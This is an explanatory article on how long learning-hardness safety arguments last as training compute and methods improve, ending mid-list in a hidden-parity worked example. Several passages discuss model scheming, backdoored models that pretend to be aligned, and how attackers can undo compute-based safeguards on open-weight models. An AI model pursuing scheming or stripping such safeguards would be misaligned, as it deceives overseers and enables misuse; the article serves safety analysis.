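# How long a safety argument based on learning hardness lasts as training compute grows

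## What the argument claims and how its expiry date is calculated

Developers of AI models sometimes have to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Much of the evidence comes from tests, in which evaluators give the model tasks and record what it does. But a model may have a dangerous behaviour that no test brought out. A learning-hardness argument instead uses the amount of computation in the training run as evidence. If learning the behaviour would have required more computation than the run used, the model cannot have learned it, whether or not the evaluators thought of the right test.

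The argument draws on computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many examples and how much computation a learner needs. These ideas are difficult to use for safety because training runs keep growing. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. An argument that is sound for this year's model may be worthless for a model built in 2035, so anyone who relies on it needs a way to work out when it stops holding.

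### Gradient training, FLOP and lower bounds

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights. A computer runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures the error, and works out for each weight how a small change would raise or lower that error. This list of sensitivities is the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

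wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇F(wₜ)

Here w is the weights, F is the error and η is the step size. Repeating the update over many small batches is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The computation it takes is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, which produced the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

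A network may be able to represent a function that training will never find. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Networks of moderate size can express any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently. If SGD always found the best weights, it could therefore learn every such function from examples, and under mild cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can do that. Ciphers depend on this, because anyone who could learn to decrypt from samples could read encrypted messages. A learning-hardness argument rests on the claim that the dangerous behaviour is one of the functions that a network can express but training cannot find.

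Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, studied a family of functions whose output rises and falls like a wave as the input moves along a hidden direction. The learner has to find that direction, but Shamir proved that almost everywhere the gradient contains virtually no information about it. The error surface can be flat nearly everywhere except very close to the right answer, so training can fail even when there are no bad solutions for it to get trapped in.

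Results of this kind are lower bounds, which prove that a task requires at least a stated amount of computation for a stated class of methods. Most are asymptotic, meaning that they describe how the required computation grows as the problem size n grows without limit, and they leave out constants. For example, "exponential in n" can describe either 2ⁿ steps or 2^(n/100) steps. At n = 100, the first is about 10³⁰ and the second is 2. An asymptotic bound therefore cannot be compared with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP until someone supplies the constants, either through a proof that keeps track of them or by measuring small cases and extrapolating. Much of the uncertainty in any expiry date comes from this step.

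### The three premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The behaviour requires the model to compute a function from some class C.
2. Training cannot learn a function from C for less than some cost L.
3. The budget B of the training run is below L.

If all three premises hold, the model does not have the behaviour. The premises need different kinds of support. Whether a behaviour requires a function from C depends on what the behaviour consists of, so a theorem about C cannot settle it. The cost L comes from a theorem, from a theorem combined with an unproved assumption, or from an extrapolated experiment. The budget B is a tally of what training used, which must be in the same unit as L. That unit can be FLOP, training examples, or attempts in reinforcement learning, and converting a bound on examples into a bound on FLOP requires a further assumption about how much computation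 each example takes. B should include everything that shaped the weights, including the training of any larger model whose outputs the model learned from.

A learning-hardness argument weakens as compute grows because it depends on the budget B. Some other arguments about what training produces don't depend on a budget. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) bounds the probability that a certain kind of training yields a dangerous predictor, and the bound holds uniformly in the training step, so the same expression covers short and long runs. That argument has its own weak points, including the assumption that training doesn't concentrate probability on the dangerous predictors, but growth in compute doesn't weaken it.

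### Margin and shelf life

The margin measures how far the budget falls short of the cost, in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten:

m = log₁₀(L/B)

A margin of 6 means that learning the behaviour would cost a million times what the run spent. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, L would be 5 × 10³² FLOP. Now let the budget grow by s OOM a year while L stays put. After t years the budget is B × 10^(st), and the margin has shrunk to m − st. It reaches zero after

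T = m/s

years, and T is the argument's shelf life. Fivefold yearly growth is 0.7 OOM, since log₁₀(5) is about 0.7. With m = 6 and s = 0.7, the shelf life is 8.6 years. An argument made in December 2026 would run out in the middle of 2035.

Because budgets grow exponentially, each further factor of ten in L adds only about 1.4 years. The date is therefore fairly insensitive to errors in L, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 moves it by just under three years. How L grows with n matters a good deal more. If L doubles each time n goes up by one, raising n by 10 adds 3 OOM and more than four years. If L grows only as n³, even doubling n adds just 0.9 OOM, or about 15 months.

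Better training methods also shorten the shelf life when they reduce the compute needed to learn the behaviour, so s should include the yearly fall in L as well as the yearly rise in B. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed halves each year. L then falls by 0.3 OOM a year, s rises to 1.0, and the shelf life falls from 8.6 years to 6.

T is the date when the assurance lapses. This may be well before any model has the behaviour, because L is a minimum and the true cost may be far higher. T applies to future models. It doesn't apply to a model whose weights nobody changes again, because B is already spent and other people's larger budgets don't affect that model. If outsiders have the weights and can continue training, T applies to that model too.

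### Four ways to expire

The formula most directly describes the case where the training budget overtakes the bound because the developer uses more compute, while the mathematics stays the same.

More efficient methods can also bring the expiry date forward, depending on how L was obtained. If L is a proved minimum for a class of methods, no method in that class can get below it. But when L estimates the compute needed by the best known method, as it does in any extrapolation from experiments, every better method lowers it. Even proved bounds often count steps or queries, and engineers can reduce the FLOP that each step takes.

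Training can also move outside the class of methods that the bound covers. Many lower bounds for gradient training are bounds for statistical query (SQ) methods, which use only noisy averages over examples, never the individual examples. Abbe and colleagues showed that whether SGD is such a method depends on b, the number of examples in a batch, and ρ, the rounding error in the gradient. When b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD is no more powerful than an SQ method, and the bound applies. When b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD can imitate any method that learns from samples, and the bound no longer applies. With gradients kept to 10 bits (ρ = 2⁻¹⁰), the bound is lost for batches under 128 examples and applies for batches of many millions. With 20 bits, it is lost for any batch under about 131,000. Going from 10 to 20 bits therefore moves a batch of 1,000 examples from the gap where neither result applies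 into the range where the bound is lost. This removes the proof that training cannot learn hard functions, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will learn them, because the imitation result uses networks built for the purpose.

Finally, a hardness assumption can turn out to be false. Many lower bounds are conditional. They show that learning is hard if some other problem is hard, and nobody has proved that the other problem is. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) describes one such result for two-layer networks, which assumes that a problem called Learning with Rounding is hard. An efficient algorithm for that problem would immediately remove the support for the bound.

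These last two risks are hard to avoid at the same time. Shamir's result on wave-like functions needs no hardness assumption, but it covers only gradient-based methods. Proving limits on everything SGD might do is notoriously hard because, as *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) points out, SGD with a free choice of architecture can simulate any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The paper gets its own SGD result by restricting the architecture and assuming that a cryptographic problem is hard.

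The formula T = m/s can account for growing compute budgets and for methods that need less compute, because both changes are gradual. A change in the class of methods or a broken assumption can suddenly make the margin meaningless, with no earlier decline as a warning, so a review schedule needs named events as well as dates.

### Who reasons this way, and who doubts it

A closely related practical argument concerns open-weight models. Because their developers publish the weights, anyone can download such a model and train it further to remove its safeguards. Several research groups have tried to make that extra training require more compute, which amounts to raising L after the model has been trained. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, preprint, February 2026) treats these efforts as one family of methods that control how fast further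 training converges. Gradient training needs more steps when the error surface curves sharply, because sharp curvature forces each step to be small. The paper's own method changes the weights to make the curvature much sharper while keeping the model's outputs practically the same.

The new method worked well against ordinary further training. Ten earlier defences all failed once the researchers varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With the new method set strongly enough, training at every rate they tried broke the model before it learned the unwanted material. Optimisers designed to cope with curvature did not overcome the defence either.

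In the same paper, Rosati and colleagues prove a limit on the whole approach. An attacker who knows enough can restore fast training with a linear increase in model size, and in the experiments this increase grew only with the logarithm of the defence's strength. Against such an attacker, the safeguard adds only a modest multiple to the margin, though the defender may believe it has added several orders of magnitude. Rosati and colleagues therefore treat slow convergence as useful protection against accidental misuse but as little security against a determined attacker. They also leave out attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch.

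*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) continues the compute-based approach with a method intended to make each training step take disproportionately more compute while adding almost none to ordinary use of the model. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) kept training past the budgets at which such safeguards are usually tested and found that most of the safeguards delayed harmful behaviour without preventing it.

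A different doubt comes from the debate over scheming, in which a model performs well in training as a means of gaining power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives this roughly a 25% chance for advanced, goal-directed models trained by standard methods. Part of his discussion resembles a learning-hardness argument. SGD changes a model by small steps, and each step has to improve performance. If turning an honest model into a schemer takes many changes that pay off only in combination, the gradient may never point that way. Carlsmith regards this as a relatively strong objection to some accounts of how scheming would arise. He will not rule out the opposite, though, since a space with enough dimensions may contain a gradual route. He also raises a more general possibility: if SGD favours one kind of model over another, enough training may lead to the favoured kind whatever path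 it takes. (He sets that possibility aside for the rest of the discussion, as an assumption.)

The second point is the bigger problem for dating safety arguments, because the claim that "training is unlikely to stumble on this" gives no value for L. It describes the path of a run of a given length, and a longer run has more chances to find another path. The essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* similarly concludes that if the path has little influence on the result, later reorganisation inside the model can invalidate a check made partway through training.

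Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an investor's essay, takes one of the more confident positions. It argues that people who want to contain AI should build the barriers out of computationally hard problems, as cryptographers do, and that no intelligence could escape such a box. That claim is about which problems a program can solve once it is running, while a learning-hardness argument is about what training can put into the program. Both have the same weakness, which is that a barrier made of hard problems stops only behaviour that requires solving one.

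### Is the dangerous behaviour in the hard class?

Theorists have studied the premise that the behaviour requires a function from C much less than they have studied L, and it is probably the weaker of the two. Lower bounds in learning theory usually concern an unknown member of a class, often one picked at random. As Shamir points out, an algorithm can "learn" a target fixed in advance by returning it without looking at any data, so a useful theorem has to keep the target hidden or restrict the algorithm. A hard class can therefore contain easy members, and a dangerous behaviour might be one of them.

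Parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even, are a clean example. They are a standard class of hard-to-learn functions when the selection of bits is secret, but if every bit is selected, there is only one such function and nothing to search for. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that a two-layer network learns this function perfectly in a polynomial number of steps if its hidden layer starts with random weights of +1 and −1.

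The behaviour may also lie outside the class, which is easy to overlook. For example, *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal proof that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the proof concerns learning from an arbitrary distribution of situations and responses, whereas human behaviour follows a particular, highly structured one. If "image recognition" replaced "human-like cognition", the same proof would show that networks cannot learn to classify the ImageNet photographs, which they have done since 2012. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to declaring one logic puzzle unsolvable because such puzzles are hard in general, when that puzzle may belong to an easy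 special type.

The objection applies to safety with little change. Misleading an evaluator, for instance, seems to draw on language, planning and some understanding of people. Ordinary training data is full of all three, and developers train for them deliberately. It is hard to see what secret, random function a model would also have to learn. The theorems themselves may also depend on weights unlike any that a real task requires. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* notes that a group of earlier hardness results, those for specific input distributions, no longer hold if the target network's weights are slightly perturbed at random, or if they merely avoid certain degenerate patterns.

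Despite the objection, the argument can still cover a narrowly defined behaviour, for example one whose definition includes the secret. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a model that behaves normally except on one trigger input, and ask when a defender can recognise the trigger as it arrives. They prove, among other results, that a class of functions which is efficiently learnable is also efficiently defendable. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to hide an undetectable backdoor. Hardness also works against the defender here, because cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient defence exists for the very broad class of polynomial-size circuits. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies the results to models that only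 pretend to be aligned, but calls its own analogy flawed.

The other way is to show that a single fixed function is hard for a particular training recipe. *On the non-universality of deep learning* does this with a symmetry. If a fully connected network starts from Gaussian random weights (drawn from a bell curve centred on zero), flipping the signs of the same coordinates in every input doesn't change how well it learns. So if SGD could learn the function, it could also learn every version of it with a secret pattern of sign flips. Under a cryptographic assumption, SGD can't learn that whole family, so it can't learn the single function either. Abbe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the parity of all bits without using a family. They show that if the weights start from a Gaussian distribution instead of at +1 and −1, noisy gradient descent with the same measure of error does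 no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

So the same function can be easy or hard to learn depending on the model's initial weights. This both supports and limits the reply. A bound of this kind covers a behaviour only under a particular training recipe, so it no longer applies when a developer starts from a pretrained model, whose weights are nothing like symmetric random noise. The claim that a model cannot decrypt messages under a random key that never appeared in its training data is narrow enough to meet the first premise, though a model that receives the key in deployment needs no training to use it. The claim that a model cannot plan to mislead its overseers is too broad to meet that premise, at least until somebody identifies the hard function that such planning requires.

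## How fast training budgets and training methods improve

The shelf life T = m/s depends on s, the number of orders of magnitude that the margin loses each year. Growing training budgets add to s for every bound, and better training methods add to it for some. Researchers have measured budget growth fairly well, but their estimates of how much methods improve each year range from hardly at all to a factor of hundreds.

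### Training compute grows faster than chip supply

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year (0.7 OOM), based on models that ranked among the five largest of their time. That growth has multiplied compute by about 10,000 since 2020. The 90% interval for the yearly rate, 4× to 6×, is narrow for this subject. A margin of 6 OOM would last 10 years at 4× and 7.7 years at 6×. Most of the growth comes from spending. Training costs rise about 3.5× a year and each dollar buys about 1.5× as much chip performance as the year before, which together give roughly 5×.

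The supply of chips grows more slowly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× (0.40 OOM) a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If training runs could grow only at that rate, a 6 OOM margin would last 15.1 years.

Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while if their developer gets a larger share of that supply. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the operating stock at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's stock triples, they would hold about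 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Their share could not grow much further, so to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level that might already be $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically.

Developers can also use the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that the largest language-model runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense. A run that has to finish on a given date and lasts D years is tied to the chips and methods available when it began. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, the run achieves an amount proportional to

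D × e^(−gD)

which is largest when D = 1/g. With methods improving 3× a year and chips 1.35×, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends the largest runs get there around May 2027, though the 90% interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers could make up for the lost growth by adding chips faster. If they didn't, yearly growth would drop from 5× to about 3.6×, and a 6 OOM margin would last nearly 11 years. The ceiling also depends on how fast methods improve. At 10× a year in place of 3×, the same formula gives a best length of only 4.6 months.

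Fivefold annual growth will therefore probably end, but nobody can say when with much confidence, and Epoch AI describes the trends on its dashboard as set to continue through 2030. If budgets grew fivefold a year for four more years and 2.5× a year after that, a 6 OOM margin would last 12 years instead of 8.6. A safety argument should still use the shorter figure, because the longer one depends on a slowdown that hasn't happened.

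### The largest known run

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, still has the largest published estimate of training compute, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate rests largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts GPT-4, from 2023, at 2.1 × 10²⁵.

Grok 4 came out seventeen months ago, and fivefold yearly growth since then would give a run about ten times as large, near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The hardware for runs well above Grok 4 exists. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated the monthly capacity of the largest site in December 2025. At that rate, the site could have repeated the Grok 4 run in about five weeks. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have capacity for over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, or nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

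So the largest publicly known budget is probably smaller than the largest real one, perhaps by a full OOM. An outsider who calculates a margin from the Grok 4 figure could overstate the shelf life by 1.4 years. A model's developer can avoid this error by adding up its own B.

When a developer publishes too little to estimate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from benchmark scores. On models whose compute was known, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about half a year of growth. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models, which use extra computation when they answer, and most frontier models are now reasoning models. Epoch AI has had only limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025, so the fivefold trend is less certain for the last year and a half than for earlier years.

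### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress usually means the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year. Despite the name, most estimates include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

The standard historical estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 3 each year. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), Ho's group analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a total reduction of about 22,000×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a critical essay of February 2026, collects two similar figures reached by other approaches. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× a year, and the falling prices of open models,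 adjusted for cheaper hardware, imply about 3×.

Experiments that hold more things fixed give much lower figures. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) uses the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model, with about 124 million weights, to a set error on a set body of text as fast as possible. Since neither the data nor the model's size may change, the records isolate improvements in architecture, optimiser and software. Together with older results for GPT-2, they imply a gain of about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026. Adding a rough allowance for better data raises this to about 2.2×. Competitors saved time almost entirely by using fewer FLOP, and running the same operations faster contributed only about 1.1×, so FLOP looks like a reasonable unit for the budget. Some of the winning tricks probably work only on small models.

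The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, is at the other end with *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level on a public index, MIRI identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. It then fitted a line through those models to estimate the yearly fall in compute needed for that level. Averaging the lines from 2023 to 2025 with subjective weights gives 60× a year, while the median line gives 16×. MIRI expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

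This is a rate for catching up to what another model has already done. Some of the models behind such figures learned from the outputs of larger "teacher" models (distillation), and the estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. If B includes the teacher's training, as it should, it already covers this saving, and including the saving in s would count it twice.

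In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho put progress at several times a year, with a best guess of 10× and an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, this time including post-training (the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason). Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Trend lines are often fitted to only a handful of models, and one gave 30,000× a year. One of Ho's papers had assumed that every lab's methods were equally good at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. Still, several imperfect estimation methods all point to fast progress. The interval deserves more weight than the best guess of 10×.

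### Gains that depend on scale, and gains that come from data

All these figures treat an improvement as a fixed multiplier. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption by training small models and removing one innovation at a time. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together everything they tested saved less than 10× at small scale. They then compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM networks that came before. The transformers' advantage grew with compute, from 7.9× at an easy error target to 29× at a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, gave 352×.

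Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360× gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. A developer training with 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20× over the same period. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the large-scale figures depend on extrapolating over several orders of magnitude.

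Their result affects a hardness estimate in a way that a yearly rate hides. Suppose L is extrapolated from experiments with today's methods to 5 × 10³² FLOP. A new method lowers L by whatever it saves at that scale, which may be much more than it saves in any run that people can afford. For illustration, say the new method saves 10× at 10²² FLOP and the saving grows by 0.2 OOM for every further OOM of compute. At 5 × 10³² FLOP it saves about 1,400×. A margin of 6 OOM then drops to 2.9 in one step, and the shelf life at fivefold yearly growth drops from 8.6 years to 4.1. A small test of the new method might have shown nothing unusual. No one has checked whether such trends continue over ten further OOM.

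The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each input. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2× relative to ordinary transformers. A safety argument should use the method that produced L as its baseline. If a team measured L with a modern transformer, L already includes the gains from abandoning LSTMs, so much of the historical 3× a year doesn't apply.

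Better data may explain much of the rest. Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), citing among other things the move from raw web text to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks developers care about. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed by 12.0×, and newer recipes cut it by 3.7×. Changing both together cut it by about 1.57× a year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they think careful filtering may matter less for big models, which have capacity to spare.

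Gundlach is only partly persuaded, and attributes much of the apparent improvement in data to better use of data. GPT-2's developers trained on the same text many times and probably used too little text. Gundlach estimates the gain from data quality alone at 2–4× over the period.

The dispute matters here because better data helps with some tasks and not others. Text filtered to raise scores on school-style questions doesn't help a model find a secret random key, but it could help a great deal with persuasion or planning if it is full of examples of them. An average rate of improvement on language-model benchmarks can therefore be far too high for one behaviour and too low for another.

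### Matching the rate to the bound

Efficiency gains on language benchmarks don't lower the proved minimum compute for a fixed class of methods. The relevant rate for such a bound is therefore the growth in training budgets alone, which is 5× a year while the trend lasts and 2.5× a year if chip supply becomes the limit.

These rates are for FLOP, but a bound may be stated in another unit, such as training examples. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text in tokens (word fragments). The usual rule for getting the most out of a compute budget is to increase N and D in equal proportion, so D grows only as the square root of compute. If the budget grows fivefold a year, D grows about 2.2× a year, or 0.35 OOM, and a margin of 6 OOM counted in examples would last about 17 years. But Patel and Han note that some developers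 train frontier models on up to 100 times more text per parameter than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A 100-fold shift multiplies D by ten for the same compute, which would shorten the 17 years by almost three.

For a measured or extrapolated cost, improvements in methods count too, and the yearly factors multiply. Here is how long a margin of 6 OOM lasts from December 2026 if L and B are both in FLOP:

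| Yearly factor | OOM a year | Shelf life | Runs out | Where the factor comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 15.1 years | early 2042 | Proved bound, budgets growing with chip sales |
| 5× | 0.70 | 8.6 years | mid-2035 | Proved bound, budgets on their current trend |
| 8× | 0.90 | 6.6 years | mid-2033 | Measured cost, methods improving 1.6× |
| 15× | 1.18 | 5.1 years | early 2032 | Measured cost, methods improving 3× |
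| 50× | 1.70 | 3.5 years | mid-2030 | Measured cost, methods improving 10× |
| 300× | 2.48 | 2.4 years | spring 2029 | Measured cost, catch-up rate of 60× |

The 300× row is a stress test because the catch-up rate describes capabilities that some model already has, whereas a learning-hardness argument about a frontier model usually concerns something no model has learned. The rate fits better when a smaller developer argues that its own model lacks a behaviour a larger model already has, although that developer's budget may not be growing fivefold. When the training compute needed to learn a behaviour has been measured at the frontier, 15× is a defensible central case and 50× a sensible cautious one.

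Multiplying the factors assumes that budgets and methods improve independently. If better methods save a lot of compute only at large scale, slower growth in compute would also slow the improvement in methods, and the lower rows would be too pessimistic in the later years.

### What automated research could change

The estimates above mostly describe research by people, but AI systems now do part of that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. As TechRadar notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, more research activity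 doesn't by itself show that progress is faster.

One measure of results suggests a modest speed-up. OpenAI keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says this score has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 14 in Epoch AI's version since late 2024. If the combined rate also rose by the 17% difference between them, the 5.1 years in the 15× row would become 4.4. The comparison is loose because the periods and the versions of the index differ, and larger budgets could have produced the same increase. According to the same report, OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the core ideas behind its latest models, although one said that an agent had suggested important ones.

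The larger effect would come if automation multiplied the speed of research on methods. Let k be that multiplier, and keep budgets at 0.70 OOM a year and methods at their historical 0.48. Then

s = 0.70 + 0.48k

With k = 2, a 6 OOM margin lasts 3.6 years, and with k = 5 it lasts 1.9 years. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so k could rise sharply before half of a margin that seems likely to last five years is used up. A proved bound doesn't contain the k term, so automated research can make it last less time only by making budgets grow faster or by taking training outside the class that the bound covers.

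Researchers disagree about how large k could become. Ho's review for Epoch AI describes models in which AI-run research keeps speeding itself up if doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho corrects them upward because they assumed only 3× yearly progress, and downward because they attributed gains from scaling up compute to research effort. Ho thinks compute will probably be a strong bottleneck.

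Data could be another limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like ones an automated researcher could find by trial and error. This suggests that progress in training data might speed up more than other kinds of progress.

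Ho still gives about a 15% chance that training methods improve by 5 orders of magnitude (OOM) within a single year once AI has automated AI research. Together with ordinary budget growth, that would shrink a 6 OOM margin on a measured compute requirement to 0.3 OOM.

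## Hidden parities: turning a proved bound into a date

Most hardness results for gradient training omit the constants needed to calculate a date. The result for hidden parities is an exception because its proof gives an explicit query count. We can therefore derive an expiry date from the theorem without extrapolating from experiments, although one step is only a heuristic.

### The task

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes the task with a light bulb and a row of n switches. Flipping any one of k particular switches always toggles the bulb, and the other switches do nothing. The learner sees many random settings of the switches, each with the state of the bulb, and has to work out which k switches matter. Formally, each example is a string of n random bits, labeled 1 if an odd number of the k secret bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

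The number of subsets that could be the secret one is

D = C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

With n = 1,000 and k = 14, D is about 1.05 × 10³¹. Each label rules out about half of the remaining candidate subsets, so a little over 100 examples are enough in principle to identify the secret one. A margin counted in examples would therefore be useless. The margin has to be in FLOP because the difficulty lies in the computation needed to search for the subset.

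The search takes a lot of compute because a near miss is no more accurate than a bad guess. Suppose a learner guesses 13 of the 14 secret bits correctly and gets one wrong. Its predicted label is then wrong whenever the bit it missed and the bit it wrongly included have odd parity, which happens half the time for random bits. A guess with no correct bits also matches the label half the time. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a guess's accuracy doesn't show which of its bits are right until all of them are.

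According to Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, a network whose number of neurons is proportional to k can compute the parity once the secret is known, however large n is, so network size is not the obstacle.

### Counting the queries

Each candidate can be written as a function that equals +1 or −1 depending on the parity of its bits. Any two different candidates are uncorrelated over random inputs, meaning their product averages to zero. To learn about the secret, a statistical query (SQ) method chooses a function h of the input, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of h times the label, accurate to within a tolerance τ. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) shows that when the input distribution is known, any other statistical query reduces to two queries of this kind and two that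 don't involve the secret.

Because the candidates are uncorrelated, the squares of h's correlations with all D of them add up to at most 1. No more than 1/τ² candidates can therefore have a correlation of τ or more with h. If the secret is one of the others, zero is an acceptable answer to the query, and the learner has ruled out at most 1/τ² candidates. To rule out half of them, it needs

q = ½τ²D

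queries. With τ = 0.001, a query rules out at most a million candidates. For n = 1,000 and k = 14, that makes about 5 × 10²⁴ queries. Reyzin's survey gives almost the same number, (Dτ² − 1)/2, as a general theorem for any class that contains D nearly uncorrelated functions.

Gradient training makes queries of this kind. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) splits the gradient into a part that doesn't depend on the labels and a part that consists of correlations with the label. Each weight contributes one such correlation, so one update of a network with N weights amounts to N queries, and U updates amount to N × U. Edelman and colleagues prove that if

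N × U ≤ ½τ²δD

then for at least one secret subset, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weights follow the same path as if the labels carried no information. Here δ allows for luck, because a run can always happen to start near the right answer.

The bound still applies to a more flexible network. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that any class of models that can express the parities inherits their hardness, at least for its worst targets.

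### Training networks on small parities

Barak and colleagues tested ordinary training on this task. They used strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with 2, 3 or 4 secret bits, and 15 kinds of small network, from single neurons to two-layer networks. Batches ranged from 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination of settings, at least 5 of 25 random trials reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. A simplified transformer also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

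Training time grew roughly as n^O(k), meaning n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to what the SQ bound requires. It grew more steeply on larger problems. The tasks were very small for a safety argument, since choosing 4 bits out of 30 gives only 27,405 candidates.

In most runs, the error stayed at the level of guessing for most of training and then fell suddenly. Random search could produce a curve like that, but it would sometimes succeed early by luck, and none of a million repeated trials did. Barak and colleagues found a different mechanism. If a neuron starts with equal weights on all n bits, its gradient is very slightly larger for the secret bits than for the others. The difference shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. SGD gradually amplifies this difference, and the researchers could see it in how far individual weights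 had moved while the loss was still flat. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a model is far from learning a parity.

### From queries to FLOP

The bound counts queries, while budgets are in FLOP. Three quantities connect them:

1. Success requires about ½τ²D queries, taking δ as 1.
2. Each weight makes one query per update, so N × U must reach that number.
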